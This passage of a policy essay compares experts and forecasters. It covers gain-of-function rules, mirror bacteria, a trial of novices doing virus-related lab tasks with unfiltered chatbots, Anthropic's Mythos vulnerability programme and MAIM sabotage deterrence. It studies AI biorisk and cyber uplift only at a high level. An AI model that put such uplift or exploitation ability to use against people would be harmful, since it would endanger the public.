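The votes are a rough test of whether the board simply deferred to the flu researchers. The same 18 people considered both papers at the same meeting, so if they had, the two papers should have fared alike. The board's own *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) recorded no dissent on Kawaoka's paper, while a third of the members opposed publishing Fouchier's. So the content of the papers mattered. But those six members had seen the same evidence as the other twelve and still disagreed. If four of the twelve had voted the other way, the 12 to 6 result would have been 8 to 10. A slightly different board could therefore have given the opposite advice on Fouchier's paper, though it would have taken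 a very different board to do so on Kawaoka's.

The organisers of a hearing control both who takes part and which facts are presented, and these are also hard to separate because people bring facts with them. Flu specialists could explain what the results meant and how they might help health workers watch for a pandemic, but few of them would have known which groups might misuse the papers. Michael Osterholm, a board member who directs CIDRAP, the infectious disease centre whose news service covered the dispute, complained to NIH afterwards that the choice of topics and speakers in March had favoured publication. If he was right, the board could have heard one-sided evidence even if its own membership was balanced.

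### Gain-of-function research

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The controversial kind can make a pathogen spread more easily, to learn what nature might produce. In 2014, after several accidents at American government laboratories, two groups of scientists formed within weeks of each other. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail experiments that could create a pandemic pathogen until their risks and benefits had been assessed, and proposed a modern version of Asilomar. Scientists for Science replied that researchers could do such work safely under existing rules. That October the government paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

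The two sides could not agree on even the rough size of the danger. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist in the Cambridge Working Group, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated it by multiplying two probabilities. They used the accident records of high-containment laboratories to put the chance that one laboratory's work would infect somebody at 0.2% a year, and they put the chance that such an infection would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%.

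0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001
0.002 × 0.60 = 0.0012

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated one pandemic for every 800 to 10,000 years of work by a single laboratory. Fouchier, using the precautions in his own laboratory, calculated less than one in 33 billion years. Even the lowest risk in the first estimate is more than three million times higher than his. Knowledge of viruses accounts for little of the gap. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a laboratory would have about as many accidents as others had had, while Fouchier assumed that several layers of protection would rarely fail together. People who study human error know more about how often such failures happen than virologists or epidemiologists do.

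The government hired a company, Gryphon Scientific, to study the risks and benefits, and a philosopher, Michael Selgelid, to analyse the ethics. Gryphon found too little data on human error to state absolute risks with confidence, so it mostly compared experiments with one another. The NSABB used both reports and concluded in 2016 that only a small share of gain-of-function work needed extra oversight. This division of labour was sensible because it separated measuring the risks and benefits from judging what was acceptable, and gave neither job to either of the rival groups, though both could comment.

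At the end of 2017 the government lifted the pause and set up a panel in the health department to review risky proposals before they were funded. It reviewed only a handful in the following years. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that funding agencies decided which projects to send to the panel. Even a panel with ideal members can do little about projects it never sees, and the agencies choosing the projects had already taken an interest in the research.

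In May 2024 the US government published broader rules. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, told the Senate that American policy had come from a long process that included commissioned reports, advisory boards and public comments. People on both sides of the debate liked the new rules. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave them an A minus, though he wanted more openness about which projects officials reviewed. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had warned against impeding useful research, also praised the rules and said their success would depend on how officials interpreted them.

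The rules were to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an order that halted funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within months. The deadline passed without one. In the meantime, officials suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of scientists' reactions. Some scientists thought tuberculosis was a poor target, since it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

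The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came in July 2026. It bans federal funding for work with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily, if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Projects that might fall under the ban go to a single independent review body. Its members must cover fields including microbiology, clinical medicine, law enforcement, cybersecurity and ethics, and must have no conflicts of interest. The body can audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers have declared harmless, which partly fixes the referral problem. It has no seats for ordinary citizens, and universities' own review groups must have at least five life scientists but need not include any local residents.

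ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, says the body will evaluate research "rigorously and impartially". One expert quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) asked "who chooses who sits at the table". The list of fields does not answer that question, because a microbiologist could come from either of the rival groups of 2014. The conflict rule could also exclude most of the people who know the experiments best, if officials count a career in the field as a conflict.

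Lipsitch, now at Stanford, said that officials could apply the new policy in ways anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. His criticism carries particular weight because he had spent more than a decade asking for stricter rules. Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) said that its broad categories would impede the response to outbreaks.

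The penalties give some support to the fear that the policy will deter researchers. Those who fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal life science funding for up to five years, while those who report too much lose only time. A cautious researcher will therefore report doubtful cases or avoid them. The drafters may have wanted this, but it puts heavy demands on the review body. According to NIH's notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), suspended projects stay suspended until the body exists and agencies have issued their guidance. The policy's deadlines for these steps were 18 October and 17 November.

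### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. A *mirror bacterium* would be made of the opposite forms. No one has made one. For years some synthetic biologists considered making one a worthwhile long-term goal, and in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants towards mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*.

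Several researchers who had hoped to make mirror bacteria became less enthusiastic once they discussed the goal with scientists in other fields, as The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes. Immunologists pointed out that immune systems might fail to recognise the bacteria. Ecologists and evolutionary biologists considered whether natural predators would leave them alone, and security specialists considered how a malicious person might use them. In December 2024 a group that included all these specialists and several of the original researchers wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Issues in Science and Technology's *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* calls the statement remarkable because influential scientists were asking for a ban in their own field.

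As with Berg's experiment, scientists in neighbouring fields raised the alarm, but this time they also helped to write the conclusion. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist who signed the warning, told AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, that an accidental release could be devastating for the whole world.

Several things made agreement easier than it had been over flu. Nobody had already made a mirror bacterium or had a finished paper waiting to be published. The flu researchers could argue that their results might help the world prepare for a pandemic, while people who wanted mirror molecules for medicines could make them by chemistry without building a cell. Slides presented at the National Academies show that the 2024 group wanted research on such molecules to continue. The scientists who changed their minds were also unusually credible by Goldman's test of interests,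 because they were arguing against their own earlier ambitions.

The later meetings are weaker evidence of agreement than you might expect from their number, because most of the bodies involved started from the same technical report, though they could reach their own conclusions. Some of the signatories now convene discussions through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* also describes an appeal at Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary meeting in 2025 and a UNESCO committee's call for a moratorium.

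The consensus against creating mirror organisms has largely held. The American policy of July 2026 bans funding for creating them, although no government has yet prohibited the work by law. The dispute is now about the steps that lead to them. Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules, objected that the discussion had "abruptly shifted to calls for hard limits on basic research and funding". In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Zhu says that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop them was growing and that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts.

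Zhu is not defending mirror bacteria, so the two positions are closer than they sound. They disagree about when making a useful molecule becomes a dangerous step toward mirror bacteria. One way to handle this is to agree in advance on points where researchers must stop and get a new decision before continuing. Ecologists and immunologists would have to help choose those points, but the American policy only lets its new review body add experts from these fields and doesn't require it to. Chemists who make mirror molecules would also have to help, because they know best how far each step leads, though an early stopping point would end their own work.

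## Do specialists judge AI better than forecasters do?

Since 2022, specialists and superforecasters have recorded forecasts on the same questions about AI systems, and enough time has passed to see whose were more accurate. Nobody can check the virologists who argued over gain-of-function research in this way, because the pandemic they argued about has not happened.

### Novices in a laboratory

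In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues reported. For eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The main measure was how many people finished three core tasks that together stand in for making a virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did (6.6%), as did four of the 77 who also had chatbots (5.2%).

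Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both percentages. The median biosecurity expert's predictions fell between those of the other two groups.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
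| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, but there were only 17 of them and their forecasts varied a lot. A significance test gives the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually want that chance to be below 5%. For the gap between virologists and everyone else, it was 6.5% for forecasts about the language model group and 18% for forecasts about the internet group. For the gap between superforecasters and all the experts combined, it was 24% and 73%, respectively. The institute also used bootstrapping, which meant drawing thousands of new samples from its own respondents to see how often the ranking of the forecasters would change by chance. The ranking stayed the same in a little over three quarters of the samples.

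The other weakness, which more respondents would not have fixed, is that everyone predicted the same trial, so one surprising result decided the whole comparison. With four successes among 77 people, the true success rate for such novices could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. The superforecasters' 8% for the internet group falls within that range, their 16% for the other group is a little above it, and the virologists' figures are far above it.

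The virologists mostly misjudged how often beginners would succeed without a language model, probably because the beginners they usually meet have a supervisor to ask, and these did not. They expected language models to raise the success rate by a third, from 30% to 40%, while superforecasters expected it to double. Comparing medians like this is rough, but it suggests that the virologists were no worse than anyone else at predicting how much the models add, which is the question that matters most for policy.

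The trial's own planners had made the same mistake. After consulting experts and running a pilot, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group, to have a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement, is

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The planners' assumptions give about 72, close to the number they recruited. The superforecasters' 8% and 16% give about 280. With so few people finishing, the actual trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The superforecasters could not have helped, because Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, when the trial was nearly over. Still, it is a good example of what a mistaken expert judgement can cost. Policymakers got a trial that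 could not rule out a substantial effect.

The planners made the opposite error on one task, growing human cells. They expected novices to fail because people normally learn the skill from a mentor, but 55% of the internet group succeeded. So assuming that experts generally underrate the difficulty of their own craft would not have corrected the forecasts.

Some results suggested that the models helped. People with access to them were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis combining all the tasks estimated that people with access succeeded on a typical task at about 1.4 times the internet group's rate, though the plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people without the models became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped, while people with them became less convinced.

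Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. After the institute's respondents saw the 2025 results, their median forecast was that 7% of the model group would succeed if the trial were run in 2026, and 11% if it were run in 2030. That forecast may be too low, since Rodriguez and colleagues have found that 2026 models avoid some of the bad advice that held the novices back.

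### From the trial to the risk

The institute also asked its respondents for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Among the 15 people who forecast the trial most accurately (ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists), the median was 0.18%. That difference is small compared with the spread of answers, since a quarter of all respondents said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. How accurately people forecast what novices would do in a laboratory had little bearing on how likely they thought an outbreak was.

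Sixty-five of the 77 answered again three months later, when they knew the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. When the institute asked them to imagine a trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. So respondents thought a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

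An earlier study by the institute, published in 2025, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters a similar question about human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, and said it would rise to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of difficult questions about practical problems in virology. Most of the experts thought that would take until after 2030. The OpenAI model that outscored 94% of virologists had reached that level by spring 2025.

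Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the risk was already five times what they had thought. But the panel that forecast the Active Site trial, after models had passed the test, still gave 0.3%. The two panels and their questions differed slightly, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people find a capability more alarming when they are asked to imagine it than once it exists. One reasonable explanation is that a high score came to seem less informative. As Hong and colleagues point out, specialists write the questions in such tests in technical language and can tell when an answer is wrong, while a novice may not know what to ask.

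The biologists underestimated the models and overestimated the novices. The subject was virology in both cases, but the mistakes were about things outside a virologist's daily work.

### How fast AI would improve

Specialists predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters predicted events related to AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were clear, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of those were about how well AI would score on particular tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

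| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The results surprised both groups, but the superforecasters had given each outcome a quarter to a half of the probability the experts had. One fast general improvement in language models drove all four results, so together they favor the experts' view of AI little more strongly than one result would, perhaps by three or four to one. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to one, but only independent results would justify that.

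In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored a later set of forecasts, looking back over 18 months, and reached the same order. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had come closer but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. What those leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

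Some forecasts have been far too low. Todd, a writer on AI who expected faster progress than most, joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

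This exercise was less careful than the tournament. Todd chose which forecasts to count and graded some of Todd's own, and 18 months of unusually fast progress would make anyone who had expected a lot look accurate. The finding about company leaders is the hardest to reconcile with the advice in earlier sections. Goldman advises novices to discount experts who gain from being believed, and few people gain more from optimism about AI than the heads of AI companies. Following that advice would have meant discounting the most accurate group. The leaders presumably knew about unreleased models, so the same job gave them both their interest in being believed and their information.

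Being an AI researcher was not enough to forecast AI progress well. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 people who had published at the leading AI conferences when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem as difficult as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the seven. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, and names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who expected it.

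Todd's account of the mistakes suggests what the better forecasters knew. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and Todd predicted something between the old trend and the new one. The other mistake was to expect scores to rise by a fixed number of points. If scores double at a steady pace, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, and four doublings take a model from 2% to 32%. Someone who expected two more points each time would have predicted 10%. People can learn this without being able to train a model, but they have to watch the measurements closely.

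Forecasts over a shorter period were much better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reports in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that one survey's median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The survey's forecast for a test of simple computer tasks was 60%, but the result was 72.6%, and its forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low. A wrong assumption about the rate of growth has little effect over twelve months, but the error compounds over longer periods.

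### Skill or temperament?

Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists about the laboratory trial but less accurate about AI progress. One explanation is that forecasting skill helps predict what people will manage to do, while knowledge of AI helps predict what a model can do. This fits some other results. Most forecasters, like Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

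But superforecasters may expect less change than specialists do, whatever the subject. The 2022 tournament supports this. By 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. Superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and domain experts 0.60 million. Climate and AI specialists both expected faster progress in their fields than superforecasters did, but only the AI specialists were right to.

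Superforecasters underestimated AI revenue, which counts against the first explanation because revenue depends on what people do with AI. A forecast about work also counts against it, since most of the forecasters Todd discusses expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Neither explanation accounts for everything, and four or five outcomes are too few to choose between them. A sensible test would be to look at a branch of AI that specialists expected to boom but that then stalled. If superforecasters did better there, that would be evidence for temperament.

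Specialists and forecasters were about equally accurate across the tournament's 38 resolved questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse. The typical participant failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was better than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, more than any difference between the participant groups. Someone commissioning a forecast would gain more by asking both groups and taking the median than by choosing the more accurate group.

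Accuracy on the short-range questions did not correlate with views on long-range risks, such as the chance of human extinction by 2100. A lawmaker therefore cannot use a good record of predicting AI benchmark results to decide whom to believe about catastrophe. Likewise, a superforecaster's mistakes about AI tests are not much evidence about the risk of nuclear war.

AI forecasters may soon make much of the comparison between specialists and human forecasters irrelevant. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that one leaderboard behind this claim compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. That is a fair criticism of the leaderboard, but Alexander also cites the Metaculus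 Cup, in which people compete against AI systems on current questions. A harder problem is that policy decisions mostly depend on *conditional* questions, such as how much the risk of an epidemic would fall if developers had to test their models. Alexander lists whether AI can answer these as an open problem. Human answers are hard to score too, because we can observe what happens with a policy or without it, but not both.

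### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Specialists have drawn opposite conclusions about AI and cybersecurity, although the argument concerns the present more than the future and the facts are largely public. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It gave the model first to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers found them. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the danger, and the White House considered rules on releasing new models. People who work in cybersecurity were calmer, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

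In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and distinguished two abilities that people in the debate had conflated. An attacker needs both *discovery*, which is finding a weakness in a program, and *exploitation*, which is working out how to use a known weakness to take control of the program.

Epoch AI combined about 15 tests of exploitation and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Sceptics who had said it was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had been looking at results for an early version of Mythos, or at tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum. People who knew how the tests worked could settle this part of the dispute.

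The available tests couldn't show whether models were getting better at finding flaws, because good models had already reached the top scores, so Epoch AI looked at how many flaws 21 notable organisations had recorded. The number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use of Anthropic's models, so a surge in searching could have produced the same increase even with an older model.

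The best check on Mythos came from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, because its maintainers had already searched it for flaws with other AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Curl is only one program, and a very well-maintained one, but a benchmark could not have provided this comparison.

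By the autumn, the argument had moved on to what happened to the flaws after Anthropic found them. VulnCheck is a security company that sells information about software weaknesses. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses Anthropic's published records to argue that the programme has produced a huge number of reports and hardly any repairs. The counts below are for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, as of 2 November 2026. All but the last come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

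| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed, by Anthropic's count | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, by VulnCheck's count | 217 |

Anthropic can say that 94.2% of its findings are real (6,009 of 6,376). VulnCheck can say that maintainers have fixed 0.6% of them (217 of 37,966). Dividing Anthropic's own count of fixes by the number of reports that maintainers received gives 12%. All three figures are correct, but developers who want to know whether the model can find flaws need a different figure from defenders who want to know whether the software is safer.

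Some of VulnCheck's criticism rests on misread definitions, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of both sets of numbers, also concluded. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump in duplicates from two to 1,670 in two months does not prove, as VulnCheck claims, that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic sat on them. It also explains that the 94.2% includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix, so a rise in duplicates could not lower it. VulnCheck's figure of only 15 new fixes since early September is the change in the ledger, whereas the number of fixes on Anthropic's dashboard rose by about 200, from 421 to 629. Patrick Garrity, who wrote both of VulnCheck's reviews, had noticed a mismatch between the two records in September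 and suspected poor record-keeping.

VulnCheck also points out that attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws it has tracked that were found by Anthropic. This is weak evidence against Anthropic, since the aim was to get the flaws fixed before anyone used them.

The remaining criticism is about the work of sorting the reports. Anthropic admits in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that the security firms cannot keep up, so it has begun to send many reports straight to maintainers who ask for them. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone out this way, and Anthropic warns that they may contain false alarms. That month Stenberg said he had received 45 reports about curl. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers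 Few Fixes*. If, as seems likely, no firm had checked these reports, they don't contradict the 94.2%, but maintainers still have to read them.

Maintainers also judge flaws less severe than the model does. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer knows whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and whether the program was meant to withstand that kind of attack. A model that reads the code can miss both. Maintainers have a reason to play a flaw down, since they would have to fix it, but a 40-point gap is too big for that to be the only cause.

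Organisations with paid security staff have fared better. Anthropic reported in May that a release from its partner Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. KIberblick notes that partners' repairs to their own products do not appear in the ledger, so VulnCheck's figures leave out the part of the programme that may have worked best. The figures are a fairly good description of what happens when volunteers receive that many reports.

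Anthropic and its critic disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both say that AI is good at finding flaws and that people can't check the results fast enough, and Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure than the share of findings that are real. A government could use Epoch AI's tests to judge how dangerous the model would be in an attacker's hands, but only maintainers could judge how useful the model's reports were to a defender. Neither count of fixes is quite enough, because a patch protects nobody until users install it, and the dashboard does not measure how many have.

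## What happens when AI policy borrows from nuclear policy?

No country has signed a treaty limiting the development of advanced AI, so officials have no record of how well one works. People who propose limits therefore often reason from nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Nuclear specialists have responded in detail to some of the proposals that borrow from nuclear policy, and those proposals have since changed.

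### An atomic agency for AI

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" (International Atomic Energy Agency) for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They proposed that an international authority inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and restrict its deployment if necessary. Smaller projects would be exempt. The comparison still has supporters. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), by Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, counts nuclear weapons among the global risks that the world has governed before.

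The IAEA helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. It also runs *safeguards*, which are checks that a country without nuclear weapons is not diverting material from civil plants to make them. The country declares its material, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they measure:

Missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

A small gap between a plant's records and its measured stock doesn't prove theft, because every measurement has some error. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras.

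International nuclear inspections depend on each country's consent. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors checked the material it had declared. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each country decides whether to accept it. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily. Two of them, the United States and China, lead in AI. The AI agency OpenAI proposed would mostly inspect the countries where the IAEA has the least authority.

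Nuclear specialists objected within weeks, though on other grounds. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that countries act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and agree on what it is. They had agreed about nuclear weapons, but nobody had yet established how AI could destroy the world. The history supports Stewart but also suggests that agreement is not enough. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the United States offered to hand nuclear technology to an international body under the Baruch Plan. According to a RAND study that Hatz describes, the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance, and the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and both gained from stopping the spread of weapons. OpenAI's leaders had also suggested limiting how fast the most advanced AI could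 improve each year. Since their company was ahead at the time, a rival government could easily have read this as Moscow read the Baruch Plan.

Afina and Lewis (2023), from the London think tank Chatham House, made a more technical objection in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of either. AI is essentially software, so they thought it would be difficult or impossible to contain, especially once developers publish their models. They wanted staged releases, as with new medicines, and an international panel to assess the evidence, as there is for climate change. They also saw "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI. Later tests have given much better evidence that models can help with virology and hacking, but they cannot show that AI would cause human extinction.

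Afina and Lewis's technical objection applies much better to finished models than to training them. Anyone can copy a finished model and leave the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. But training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity, and Afina and Lewis mention the supercomputers and heavy investment involved. An agency might therefore be able to monitor training even if it could not stop a released model from spreading. In October 2026, Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy still told Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

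Critics also point out that private companies dominate AI. According to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. This makes AI unlike the early nuclear programmes, but it is a weaker objection to inspections, since inspectors have visited private factories under the chemical weapons treaty since the 1990s. A more serious difficulty is that AI has thousands of uses. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that the comparison raises false hopes of control and distracts from rules for particular industries.

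Even a good AI inspectorate would have trouble enforcing its rules. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) examines how the IAEA and the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, handled suspected violations. After Iranian whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme, IAEA inspectors found a violation and the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions. Iran then agreed to limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief, but the United States left the deal in 2018. When the OPCW found Syria in violation, Russia used its Security Council veto to block tougher measures. The United States and China also have vetoes, so an AI agency that referred violations to the council could do little against either of them.

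Wasil still thinks several parts of the model are worth keeping. The IAEA employs scientists whom many governments trust to report what they see, and it runs a centre that shares information in emergencies. Governments can copy the emergency centre without agreeing on any limits. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The agreement is far less than OpenAI's leaders had proposed, but it does not require either country to admit inspectors.

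### Deterrence by sabotage

In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. The paper argues that a country with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, perhaps by hacking a training run or, as a last resort, bombing a data centre. Fear of sabotage would then discourage every country from racing ahead. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), a name that echoes *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), in which nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked first.

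The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research group that wants to stop countries from building superintelligence too soon. In its *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis tested MAIM against conditions for successful deterrence that he took from the work of Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND. Mazarr criticised MAIM directly in a commentary with two colleagues, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

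A government that threatens a rival over AI development has to be able to tell when the rival has crossed the line. Hendrycks proposed drawing the line at an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people, and expected this to take months and to be noticeable. Abecassis doubted that it would take that long. Even if it did, AI already speeds up AI research and its contribution grows gradually, so the line wouldn't be crossed on any one day. Developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will do, and a foreign government would know less than they do. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes this difficulty its main objection to deterrence.

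Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a deterrent can be vague. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, so the vagueness there is about how the United States would respond, whereas with AI the event itself may go unnoticed. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to demand inspections, backed by the threat of sabotage. Abecassis had already called this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

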